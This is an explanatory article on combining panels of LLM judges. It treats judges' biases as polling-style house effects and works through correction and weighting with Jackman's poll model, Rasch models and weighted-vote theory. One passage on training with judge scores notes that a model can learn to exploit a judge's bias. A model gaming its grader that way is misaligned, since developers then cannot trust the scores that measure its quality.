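# Correcting house effects when combining several AI judges

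## AI judges, panels and house effects

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models. A program can't check a summary, a legal memo or a piece of advice against a key because there is no single correct version, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers now use LLM judges for much of this grading. They often use a panel, which is a set of LLM judges that grade the same items and whose verdicts are combined into one.

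AI judges disagree in stable ways. One model marks everything low, while another scores long answers above short ones of equal merit. Anyone combining judges must decide whether to weight them equally or to estimate and adjust for these leanings.

### What a judge does and where its verdicts go

Most judges either score one answer on a scale or compare two answers. To score an answer, the judge receives the question, the answer and an instruction. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with written reasoning before the number. A judge might give a 7 to an explanation of tides that is mostly sound but leaves out the sun's role. In a comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same request, such as two apology letters to a customer, and returns "A", "B" or, if the prompt permits it, "tie".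 *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links comparisons mainly to collecting preference data, and single scores to work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading students.

*MAWILE* (2026), which presents a workbench for inspecting judges, divides a judge into five parts: the model with its sampling settings, the prompt, the scoring rubric, the code that extracts the verdict, and the set of verdicts the judge may return. Changing any of them can change the results. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) changed only the output format, from a structured record to a single symbol, keeping the model, prompt, temperature and random seed fixed. The two sets of verdicts matched on 47.2% of 500 items. An estimate of a judge's leanings therefore applies to one configuration and may not carry over to the same model under another prompt.

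Leaderboards are the most visible use of AI judges. Artificial Analysis publishes a widely read ranking of language models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one benchmark in which a single judge decides, criterion by criterion, whether an answer about a long document passes. Companies also use judges privately to choose between models and configurations, and *JuStRank*, by Gera, Boni and colleagues, tests judges on this task. A judge can also pick the best of several answers from one model to the same question.

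Judges' verdicts are also used to train models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a range of language models to label pairs of answers, and the labels helped to train reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Autorubric* (2026) used a judge's score directly as the reward, at a judging cost of about $12 for 50 training steps. Such training rewards whatever raises the judge's score, so the model can learn the judge's bias.

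### Why people combine judges

The current practice goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a "panel of LLM evaluators". Most evaluations at the time relied on one large model, GPT-4. That was costly, and models tend to score their own output generously. Verga and colleagues replaced the single judge with three small models, Command R (Cohere), Haiku (Anthropic) and GPT-3.5 (OpenAI). They credited a 2023 multi-judge method that had used only large models and only comparisons.

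They combined the verdicts in two ways, both of which gave every judge equal weight. For right-or-wrong grading they took a majority vote, so two "correct" verdicts and one "incorrect" gave "correct". For scores from 1 to 5 they took the plain average, because three judges using a five-point scale often produce no majority. Scores of 3, 4 and 5, for example, gave 4.

On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.763 compared with 0.627 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Part of that gap came from the prompt, since GPT-4 reached 0.725 when instructed not to overthink. The panel also did not always beat its own members. On another dataset, HotpotQA, Haiku alone scored 0.873 and the panel 0.867. But the panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4, and it performed consistently across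 tasks while the best single judge kept changing, which makes it valuable to someone who does not know in advance which judge to trust.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the hope that more judges mean better verdicts to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. The theorem holds that a majority vote grows more accurate as voters join, provided each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. If each judge is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three judges and about 98% with nine. LLM judges often make the same mistakes on the same items, so real panels can fall well short of these figures.

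Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky showed in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted judge can bias standard pooling, such as a plain average, without limit. For example, if two judges give an answer 8 out of 10 and a third, stuck in a refusal, returns 1 for everything, the average drops to 5.7.

Some leaderboards that advertise a panel of judges do not combine the judges' verdicts on each item. Artificial Analysis uses a three-judge majority for one of its benchmarks, but for its office-work benchmark, AA-Briefcase, it draws one judge for each comparison from a pool of three, each from a different developer. This is meant to reduce bias toward submissions from a judge's own model family. Because each comparison gets only one verdict, the judges' biases can offset one another only across many comparisons.

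### House effects and the four parts of a score

Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's polling site, defines a house effect as a persistent difference between one firm's polls and other firms' polls of the same race. If a firm's polls are on average 3 points more favourable to Democrats than other polls from the same period, it has a house effect of 3 points towards Democrats.

An LLM judge's house effect is any stable leaning relative to a stated reference, such as the panel's average or a set of human marks. The choice of reference matters little for comparing judges with each other. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the strictness of twelve judges against human marks and then against the judges' own average. The order of the judges and the distances between them stayed the same. Only the zero point changed, so a judge's strictness relative to the panel's average does not show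 whether it is stricter than people are.

A judge's score on a scale then has four parts:

score = quality + severity + conditional leaning + noise

The score should measure quality. Severity is the constant part of the house effect, the amount by which a judge scores every item below the reference (a strict judge) or above it (a lenient one). It cancels out when a judge compares two answers, because the same shift applies to both.

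A conditional leaning is the part of a judge's house effect that depends on the answer, and it still affects the result when answers are compared. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's guidance on auditing judges lists several such leanings: higher scores for longer answers, different verdicts when the options are swapped, too much weight on grammar and formatting, and higher scores for answers from related models. Judges can lean in different directions. Of the five judges Soumik tested for length bias in *Judging the Judges*, three favoured longer answers, one favoured shorter ones and one was close to neutral.

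Noise is the variation that remains when the same judge grades the same answer again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second call can return a different score.

Sunkavalli's study used a crossed design, in which twelve judges each marked the same 977 Brazilian exam essays three times. Differences between essays accounted for about 57% of the variation in scores, differences in the judges' severity for 17%, individual judges' reactions to particular essays for 14%, and noise for 8%. These shares match the four parts only roughly. The 14% combines conditional leanings with one-off disagreements that aren't tied to any identifiable feature of the essay. The 57% covers everything on which the judges agree, including any leaning they all share.

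### What repetition removes

Asking the same judge many times is the cheapest way to get more verdicts, but it removes only the noise and leaves the judge's biases in place. For example, a hypothetical judge scores every answer 1 point too low but adds 1.5 points to long ones. If a short answer deserves a 7 and a long one deserves a 6, repeated scoring will bring the judge's averages closer to 6 for the short answer and 6.5 for the long one, so the worse answer still ranks higher.

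| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 7 | 6 |
| Severity | −1 | −1 |
| Leaning toward length | 0 | +1.5 |
| Noise on the first call | +1 | −1 |
| Score on the first call | 7 | 5.5 |
| Average of many calls | about 6 | about 6.5 |

On the first call, the noise happens to offset the judge's bias, and the better answer wins. Over a hundred calls the noise averages out, and the better answer scores about 6 while the weaker one scores about 6.5. Adding back the point for severity raises both scores by 1, so the weaker answer still wins. Correcting the order requires subtracting the 1.5 points that the weaker answer gained for length.

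Real judges behave much like this. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over repeated calls to one small model on a deliberately tricky set of comparisons. The model chose correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, all worse than chance. Its repeated votes nearly always contained the same errors. Sunkavalli likewise found that repetition made a judge's scores more reproducible but not more accurate.

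Judges also differ in how noisy their verdicts are. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), three small models graded translations. The standard deviation of the noise in single verdicts ranged from 0.072 to 0.346 across the models, and taking the majority of five votes lowered it only to 0.274 for the noisiest model.

### Correcting a judge and weighting a judge

Correcting a judge and weighting it address different problems. Correcting shifts the judge's scores to offset a house effect, while weighting changes how much its verdict counts in the combined result.

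If three answers deserve scores of 5, 7 and 9, a strict judge might give them 3, 5 and 7. Adding 2 points to each score fully corrects the strictness, and reducing the judge's weight would discard good information. A second judge might give all three answers a 7. Its average is right, so its scores need no shift, but they don't distinguish the answers, so it should get little or no weight. The second judge lacks reliability, which is how well a judge's verdicts separate better answers from worse ones, regardless of its severity. Reliability weighting gives more reliable judges more weight.

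Conditional leanings are harder to correct than severity because the size of the shift depends on the answer. Correcting a leaning requires knowing which feature triggers it and measuring that feature in each answer.

Silver Bulletin adjusts a polling firm's numbers to offset its house effect and separately gives more weight to firms with better ratings. Artificial Analysis now does something similar on its AI leaderboards, fitting some of its ratings with a statistical model that includes a term for the quality of the judging, estimated from past verdicts. The change moved the ratings but largely preserved the order of the models, which doesn't show whether the new ratings are more accurate.

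### Human labels as a standard

Measuring how close a judge's scores are to the truth requires a standard. For most open-ended answers, the only one available is human labels, which are the scores or choices that people give to the same items. An anchor set is a collection of items with trusted human labels. Researchers use it to set the zero point of the scale, so that "strict" means stricter than people, or to estimate how often each judge errs.

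People often disagree too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between an LLM judge and a human expert on its main coding question, and 0.54 between two human experts. A judge at that level has almost no room to show improvement, because a higher kappa could mean either that the judge is better or that it happens to share the first expert's habits. The room for improvement varies by task. On one of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753, while humans reached 0.920.

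The choice of annotators also matters. Jha examined comparisons labelled by both paid crowd workers and screened experts. Two experts on the same item disagreed half the time. Even on the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowd picked opposite winners in 9.2% of cases, and Jha treats that as a minimum because unanimous items are easier. Three LLM judges all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A correction fitted to crowd labels may therefore move a judge's verdicts away from expert opinion.

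One response is to compare a panel's votes with the whole spread of human answers instead of a single right label. Li, Yu and Li (2026) did this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a panel does well when its votes split in about the same way. This works much better for questions on which reasonable people differ than for a mathematical proof or a drug dose, where a minority of annotators may simply be wrong.

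### The question

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether removing each judge's estimated house effect and giving more reliable judges more weight produces better combined judgments than equal votes. Polling has a long record of both adjustments, which can be checked against election results, and statistical theory identifies when each should help. Controlled experiments vary one feature of an answer, such as its length or author, and measure how much the verdict changes. Crossed rating studies separate judges' severity from item quality. Other studies compare equal and weighted votes on the same benchmark verdicts, or fit corrections to an anchor set and test them on new human labels. Researchers have also studied how adjustment fails when judges share errors or the weights are based on too little data.

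## What election polling shows about house effects

Election polls come from firms with different methods and leanings, and the official count later shows how far each poll was off. Forecasters still disagree about whether to correct for these leanings. According to *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024), the Princeton Election Consortium simply averages the polls, while FiveThirtyEight and the New York Times correct for house effects.

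### Jackman's model

Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005) used the 2004 Australian election to show how to separate house effects from real changes in opinion. The governing Coalition of Liberals and Nationals faced the Labor Party. Australians rank the candidates, so pollsters report a two-party share, which counts each vote for a smaller party towards whichever of the two the voter ranked higher.

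Five organisations published 66 polls between mid-June and the election on 9 October, with more than 72,000 interviews in total. The polls put the Coalition's two-party share between 42% and 54%, a wider range than the results of all 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between the organisations accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls' estimates.

Jackman treats each poll as a sum of three parts:

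poll result = true support on that day + house effect + sampling error

The sampling error follows a normal distribution, and its spread depends on the number of interviews. For a poll of 1,400 people in a close race, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points. Each organisation's house effect is a fixed number throughout the campaign. When Jackman asked, all five organisations said they had not changed their procedures during the campaign.

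True support changes from day to day, so the model needs a second equation:

support today = support yesterday + a small random change

Statisticians call this a random walk. It links the days together, so polls taken before and after a day without polling still give information about that day, and 66 polls can support estimates for 114 days.

The model estimates daily support, the five house effects and the typical size of the daily change together. If Roy Morgan reports 48%, support may be 48%, Morgan's polls may tend to understate it, or the sample may be off by chance, and we can't tell which from one poll. But if Morgan keeps reporting about 5 points less than Galaxy over the same weeks, a house effect explains the gap better than chance or a change of opinion.

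The model also gives larger polls more weight. If one firm finds 53% from 1,400 interviews and another finds 50% from 2,500, the weighted estimate is 51.1%, compared with a plain average of 51.5%. These weights reflect only sampling error. A large poll with a strong leaning would still get a large weight, so the model also has to remove the house effect.

The table gives Jackman's estimates in percentage points. A negative number means the poll understated the Coalition. The last column shows each effect minus the average of the five.

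| Organisation | Main method | House effect relative to the election result | 95% interval | House effect relative to the five-firm average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU/ninemsn | Online | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 | −2.8 |
| Roy Morgan | Face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 | −2.0 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 | 0.0 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 | +1.8 |
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 | +3.0 |

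Effects this large can distort a plain average whenever the mix of pollsters changes. If Galaxy publishes one week and Morgan the next, reported support drops by 5 points even if no voter has changed sides.

### The zero-point problem

From polls alone, an analyst can estimate only the differences between firms' house effects. Suppose Morgan reports 48%. That result is equally consistent with true support of 53% and a house effect of −5, or true support of 50% and a house effect of −2. Adding 3 points to every firm's house effect and subtracting 3 from true support on every day leaves all the predicted poll results unchanged. More polls from the same firms don't help, so the analyst has to set the zero point some other way.

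One option is to force the house effects to average zero, which assumes that the polling industry as a whole is right. An analyst can do this before the election, and it preserves the differences between firms. But in 2004 the assumption was wrong by nearly 3 points. It would have put the Coalition just under 50% on the day it won 52.7%. Galaxy, the most accurate firm, would have looked the most biased, and Newspoll would have looked neutral. Jackman used this assumption in a version written before the election but later concluded that the data did not support it.

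The published model instead fixes support on election day at the official result of 52.74%. With this anchor, a house effect of zero means no bias, but the anchor is available only after the election. The model also assumes that each firm's bias stayed constant, so that a gap measured against the result applies to polls from months earlier. De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli object in *Preelectoral Polls Variability* that anchoring requires strong assumptions about how voters' preferences change over time. Their own model of Italian polls has no anchor, and they accept that its trend line combines true support with an unknown bias common to all the pollsters.

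Jackman suggested using the 2004 house effects to correct polls at the next election. That works only if the effects last, and Newspoll's didn't last. Bonham (2019) reports that Newspoll's final poll in 2007 gave Labor 52%, close to the result of 52.7%. Correcting that poll for the 2004 house effect would have lowered Labor's share to about 49%, wrongly implying that it would lose.

A pollster's house effect can reverse when its methods change. In *The Campaign that Wasn't*, Jackman and Mansillo tracked ten polling organisations between the 2013 and 2016 elections, using a model anchored to both results. Newspoll understated Labor's first-choice vote by 1.9 points until mid-2015, when another company took over the polling and switched to automated calls and online panels. The new Newspoll overstated Labor by 1.9 points. Applying the old correction to the new polls would have added another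 1.9 points to Labor's vote, doubling the error.

Italian evidence is mixed on whether a polling firm's house effects persist from one election to the next. De Stefano and colleagues compared the elections of 2006, 2008 and 2013 and found that one firm, SWG, leaned in similar directions each time. Another was consistent except on one party, and two others showed no stable pattern. House effects were also larger when new parties appeared, probably because pollsters often adjust their samples using people's past votes, which give little information about support for a party that did not exist at the last election.

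### Shrinking uncertain estimates

A firm with only one or two polls can look biased by chance. Partial pooling reduces this risk by pulling each estimated house effect towards zero, and it pulls harder when the firm has published fewer polls.

The Economist's 2020 US election forecast, by Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, used this method. It began with a prior, which is an assumption about the likely size of house effects before the polls come in. The prior was a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points of vote share, so most house effects would be smaller than 2 points. In a simple case, the shrunken estimate is:

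estimate = observed gap × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the prior, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one poll, and n is the number of polls. Suppose τ is 1.5, σ is 2, and a firm's polls average 3 points more favourable to one candidate than expected. After one poll, the estimated house effect is 1.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.3 to 3.4. After nine polls, the estimate rises to 2.5 points and the interval is about half as wide.

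The Economist's fitted house effects ranged from about 2 points towards Biden to 3 points towards Trump, and most were within 1 point of zero. The uncertainty for any single firm was large, so the estimates were a poor basis for ranking pollsters.

Shrinkage also makes small house effects harder to interpret. In De Stefano and colleagues' analysis, Ipsos had a small effect in 2006, but it had published few polls, so the model may have pulled its estimate towards zero. In 2013 Tecnè had the smallest effect despite having published two to four times as many polls as other firms. Shrinkage affected its estimate much less, so the estimate is better evidence of a small leaning.

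Pulling every firm's house effect towards zero also leaves the zero-point problem unsolved, because it treats the industry's average as roughly right. Forecasters therefore include separate terms for errors that many polls share. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) lists several in the Economist's model, including one for a party's supporters becoming less willing to answer polls. The forecasting model in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) also combines house effects centred on zero with terms for bias across a whole election and across related states. Such terms help a forecast reflect its uncertainty more accurately, but before the election they give little indication of the direction of the shared error.

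### The error that pollsters share

House-effect corrections remove the differences between polling firms. They improve the final estimate less when more of the error is common to all the firms.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 US state-level elections from 1998 to 2014. The root-mean-square error was about 3.5 points of vote share, roughly twice what the firms' reported margins of error implied. The paper split this error into a bias shared by all polls of an election and the remaining variation, which included house effects. Ignoring direction, the shared bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races.

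Averaging polls does not reduce the bias they share. If nine polls each have 3 points of independent error and 2 points of shared bias, their average has 1 point of independent error but still has 2 points of shared bias.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that the shared bias favoured different parties in different elections, so the errors roughly cancelled across all the elections. Polls can therefore have no overall lean over many elections and still have a sizeable bias in each one.

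Two reports for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, cover more recent elections. They measure error on the margin between the candidates, so a shift of 1 point of vote share from one candidate to the other counts as 2. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that national polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign missed the margin by 4.5 points on average. After errors in opposite directions cancelled, the average error was 3.9 points in Biden's favour. Polls overstated Democratic support whatever their interviewing or sampling method, so giving more weight to a better method would not have removed the bias. The researchers ruled out several explanations but could not identify the cause, because they did not know how people who refused to answer polls had voted.

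The polls did better in 2024, but their errors again ran mostly in one direction. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reports that national polls missed by 2.6 points on average, and by 2.5 points after errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Polls understated the Republicans relative to the Democrats for the third presidential election in a row.

An obvious correction is to subtract the last election's shared error from the next election's polls. The national figures in Pasek and colleagues' report provide a simple test of this method. In the table, positive numbers mean the polls were too favourable to the Democrat. The correction for 2004, for example, subtracts the 2000 error of −3.3 points.

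| Election | Average error on the margin | Error after subtracting the previous election's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | +1.4 | +4.7 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | −1.2 |

The correction would have helped in 2012, 2020 and 2024 and hurt in the other three years, raising the average size of the error from about 2 points to 2.8. Six elections are too few to rule out that a more careful correction, such as subtracting only part of the previous error, would help. But they show that correcting for an accurately measured past bias can make the next estimate worse.

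Weighting firms by past accuracy can also reward a partisan lean that happened to offset the error in other polls. Pasek and colleagues found that Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate in 2024, but they found no such advantage in 2022, when polls did not overstate the Democrats. These firms usually report better numbers for Republicans, which makes them more accurate when the other polls lean Democratic. A forecaster who took their 2024 accuracy as a sign of better polling could give them extra weight in a year when their lean adds to the error.

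### Herding and agreement

Close agreement between polls can come from herding, which means adjusting results to match what other firms have published, so it doesn't necessarily show that the polls are accurate. Firms have a commercial reason to herd. According to the Australian publication Inside Story, Roy Morgan predicted a big Labor win in 2001 while the other pollsters pointed to a Coalition victory. The Coalition won, and Morgan lost its contract with the Bulletin magazine the next year.

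Herding makes house effects look smaller and removes independent information from the average. Polls that agree more closely than random sampling should allow are one warning sign. Five independent polls of 1,500 people would typically span about 3 points in a close race. Before the 2019 Australian election, the polls' two-party figures stayed within a single point, according to Armarium Interreta's *causes of the 2019 australian polling failure* (2021), and they all picked the wrong winner. Polls had also clustered suspiciously in 2016, when they were accurate, so tight agreement did not reliably indicate either accuracy or error.

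Firms can also agree without copying one another. In the most contested US states, the standard deviation of presidential polls fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024. Pasek and colleagues tested for herding by comparing each poll with two averages of other polls, one from the week before its release and one from the week after. A firm that adjusts its results to match published polls should land closer to the earlier average. Only one firm was significantly closer to the earlier average than to the later one.

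The researchers also took raw data from several pollsters and adjusted all of it to match the same population figures and the 2020 vote. This brought the results about as close together as the pollsters' own weighted figures. Similar methods could therefore explain why the pollsters agree, and could also give them all the same blind spot.

Weighting can do little about an error that all the polls share, as the 2025 Australian election shows. Goot reports in *The polls* that ten firms' final polls put Labor's two-party share between 51% and 53%, but Labor won 55.2%. Any weighted average of those polls has to fall between 51% and 53%, so even the best weights would have left an error of at least 2.2 points. The possible causes Goot considers include herding, survey errors common to most of the polls, and a shared expectation that Labor would not win by much.

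### From pollsters to AI judges

Jackman's model adapts easily to a panel of AI judges, with the quality of an answer replacing true support on a given day and a judge's severity replacing the house effect. Partial pooling suits a judge that has scored only a few items. House effects can reverse, as Newspoll's did in 2015, so it is worth re-estimating a judge's leanings whenever its developer updates the underlying model.

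AI judges are in some ways easier to study than pollsters. Polls happen on different days, so Jackman needed the random walk to separate changes in opinion from differences between firms. AI judges can all score the same thousand answers, which makes their relative severity easy to measure. Measuring a judge's noise is also cheap because the same call can be repeated, while repeating a poll means paying for new interviews with different people.

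When every judge scores every answer, differences in severity don't change the ranking. They distort it when different judges score different answers, just as house effects distort a polling trend when one pollster, Galaxy, publishes one week and another, Morgan, the next.

Judges that receive each answer separately can't herd by copying one another's verdicts. They can still agree because they have similar training, much as pollsters agree because they adjust their samples in similar ways.

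The greatest disadvantage of AI judging compared with polling is that it has no official result to check scores against. The zero-point problem applies to judges too, since their scores alone cannot separate an answer's quality from a bias that every judge shares. Human labels on an anchor set are the nearest substitute for an official result. Pollsters could not reliably predict the direction of their next shared error even though the official count gave them an agreed answer at every election.

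## The theory of correcting and weighting judges

The four parts of an AI judge's score form an additive model. For judge *j* and answer *i*:

score = quality of *i* + severity of *j* + leaning of *j* on *i* + noise

From this equation we can work out when estimating a judge's house effect can improve a panel's verdict and when it makes no difference.

### When a correction changes the result

Suppose every judge scores every answer and the panel's result is the plain average. The gap between two answers' averages is then:

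gap = difference in quality + difference in the panel's average leaning + noise

Correcting for severity cannot improve the ranking, because each judge's severity shifts the scores of both answers by the same amount. This is also true of a weighted average if each judge's weight is the same for every answer.

A correction can matter in three situations: different judges score different answers, the panel turns scores into votes before combining them, or a judge's leaning depends on the answer.

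Panels often split the work among judges to save money. Suppose three judges have all scored the same 40 answers, with averages of 7.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Relative to the panel's average of 6.5, their severities are +1 (lenient), −1 (strict) and 0 (neutral). Two new answers, X and Y, then go to different pairs of judges.

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 5.5 |
| Strict judge (−1) | 5 | |
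| Neutral judge (0) | 6 | 5.5 |
| Lenient judge (+1) | | 6.5 |
| Average of raw scores | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Average after correction | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The raw averages put Y ahead because the lenient judge scored it. Subtracting each judge's severity reverses the order and puts the better answer first.

This correction depends on the answers the judges share. If a single score typically differs from the model's prediction by 1 point, the gap between two judges' averages over 40 shared answers has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Over eight shared answers, the standard error is 0.5 points, half the size of the severities in the example. If two judges share no answers and no third judge links them, a gap between their averages could come from the judges or from the answers.

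Assigning one randomly drawn judge to each answer reduces the problem for a leaderboard that averages many answers from each model. The judges' severities in the example add an error of about 0.8 points to a single answer's score but only about 0.08 to an average over 100 answers. Correcting for severity then mainly makes the ranking more precise.

Severity also matters when judges vote pass or fail. Suppose an answer deserves 6.5, the pass mark is 6, and the judges' severities are −1, −1 and +1. The judges give it 5.5, 5.5 and 7.5, so it fails by two votes to one. Removing the severities gives three scores of 6.5 and a unanimous pass. Averaging the raw scores before applying the pass mark also passes the answer here, at 6.2, but only because the lenient judge offsets part of the others' strictness.

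A pass mark brings back the zero-point problem from polling. Adding a point to every corrected score leaves a ranking unchanged but lets more answers pass. In the pass-or-fail example, the three severities average −0.33, so measuring them against the panel's average leaves every corrected score a third of a point too low. An answer that deserves 6.2 would get a corrected score of 5.9 from all three judges and fail. Setting the zero point correctly requires an anchor set.

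Conditional leanings, which depend on traits of the answer such as its length, can change the ranking even when every judge scores every answer. Suppose three judges add 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 points to long answers. Their average leaning is +0.5, so a long answer that deserves 6 gets 6.5 and ranks above a short one that deserves 6.3.

Comparing the judges with one another doesn't correct the panel's average bias. Relative to the panel's average, the judges lean by +1, 0 and −1 on long answers. Subtracting those amounts makes the judges agree but leaves their average score for long answers half a point too high. Finding how much to subtract from the average requires an outside reference, such as human labels or an experiment that varies only length.

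### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model treats scores as unbounded numbers, but rating scales have a minimum and a maximum. A judge who is lenient by 1 point cannot give 11 out of 10 to an answer that deserves a 10. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, handles these limits by adding the effects on a log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

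Thomas Eckes explains the model in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners. For two neighbouring scores, *k* − 1 and *k*:

ln(probability of *k* / probability of *k* − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold *k*

Criterion difficulty reflects that high marks may be harder to earn for style than for accuracy. Each threshold describes how hard it is to move from one score to the next. Severity is subtracted here, so a higher number means a stricter judge, the reverse of the additive model.

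Suppose quality minus criterion difficulty minus threshold equals 1. If a judge of average severity gives one of the two neighbouring scores, it gives the higher one 73% of the time. A judge that is one unit stricter does so 50% of the time, and one that is one unit more lenient does so 88% of the time. The effect of severity shrinks as the probability approaches 0% or 100%, so leniency never pushes a score off the scale.

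The guide's main example is a German-language writing exam with 18 human raters. Their severities ran from −2.24 to +2.40 despite extensive training. For the same essay, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks were about 100 times the strictest rater's.

Raw averages would have hidden some of these differences because the raters marked different essays. Two raters gave almost identical average marks, 3.45 and 3.48, but their estimated severities were +1.83 and −1.02 because the stricter one had marked better essays. An analyst can use the fitted model to calculate a "fair score" for each essay, which is the score that a rater of average severity would have given it.

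If every judge scores every answer on every criterion, both the standard model and the additive model rank the answers in the same order as their raw totals.

The model sets the average severity to zero unless the analyst supplies an anchor. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) supplied one when they applied the model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. They fixed the comments' scores and the difficulty of the survey questions at values estimated from human ratings, so zero severity was defined relative to the human scale.

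The standard Rasch model assumes that each judge is equally strict on every kind of answer and that all judges distinguish quality equally sharply. Its fit statistics can help identify an erratic judge, but the model does not reduce that judge's weight. Analysts can add interaction terms to account for strictness that varies with the kind of answer, or use the related graded-response model to let judges differ in how sharply they distinguish quality.

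The thresholds are a check on whether judges use the scale as intended. "Strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree", but in Sachdeva and Boudol's data the thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. The language models still agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement). Judges can evidently agree while using a scale in a way its designers did not intend.

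Removing severity also leaves other disagreements. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to 17 small LLM judges that scored the same 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. After the model accounted for severity, criteria and thresholds, individual scores still differed from its predictions by a root-mean-square 0.83 points. Its estimates of summary quality correlated at only 0.37 with estimates from human ratings.

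### Weighting independent votes

Weighting accounts for some judges being more accurate than others. For numerical scores with independent noise, each judge's best weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its noise. If two unbiased judges have noise with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the first should get four times the weight of the second. The noise in the weighted average then has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.56 for the plain average.

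*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives the best rule for combining votes between two options. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short modern proof, which assumes that both options are equally likely beforehand and that the voters err independently with known accuracies.

Suppose a judge is right with probability *p*, whether the answer is good or bad. A "good" vote from this judge is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the answer is good as if it is bad. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a "good" vote therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 9, and a "bad" vote divides them by 9.

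Because the judges err independently, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds that the answer is good = sum of weights for "good" − sum of weights for "bad"

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If the total is above zero, "good" is the more probable verdict. The rule picks the more probable verdict for every pattern of votes, so no other rule can have a lower error rate under these assumptions.

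A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The weight is 0.41 at 60% accuracy, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. A judge that is right only 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, so the panel should count its vote for the opposite side.

Take a panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. A majority vote is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792

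The majority is right 79.2% of the time, less often than the best judge alone. The log-odds rule gives the best judge a weight of 2.20 and the two weaker judges a combined weight of 0.81, so the best judge always decides and the panel is right 90% of the time.

Weaker judges can help a panel that has more than one strong member. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, considered two voters who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time and the best voter alone 90%, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the two strong voters decide the outcome when they agree, and the three weaker voters break the tie when the strong voters disagree.

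The exact weights often don't matter. In that five-member panel, weights of 0.26 for each strong voter and 0.16 for each weak one produce the same decisions as 0.47 and 0.02. When three judges cast yes-or-no votes, either the majority wins or one judge always decides, unless the weights create ties or count a judge's vote in reverse.

Letting one of three judges decide alone is better than an equal vote only if that judge's odds of being right exceed the product of the other two judges' odds. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, their odds are 4 to 1 each, so the best judge would need odds above 16 to 1, or an accuracy above 94%. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80%, an equal vote is the best rule and is right 92.8% of the time.

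Large differences in accuracy matter more, because it takes a majority vote of about 40 independent judges with 60% accuracy to match one judge with 90% accuracy.

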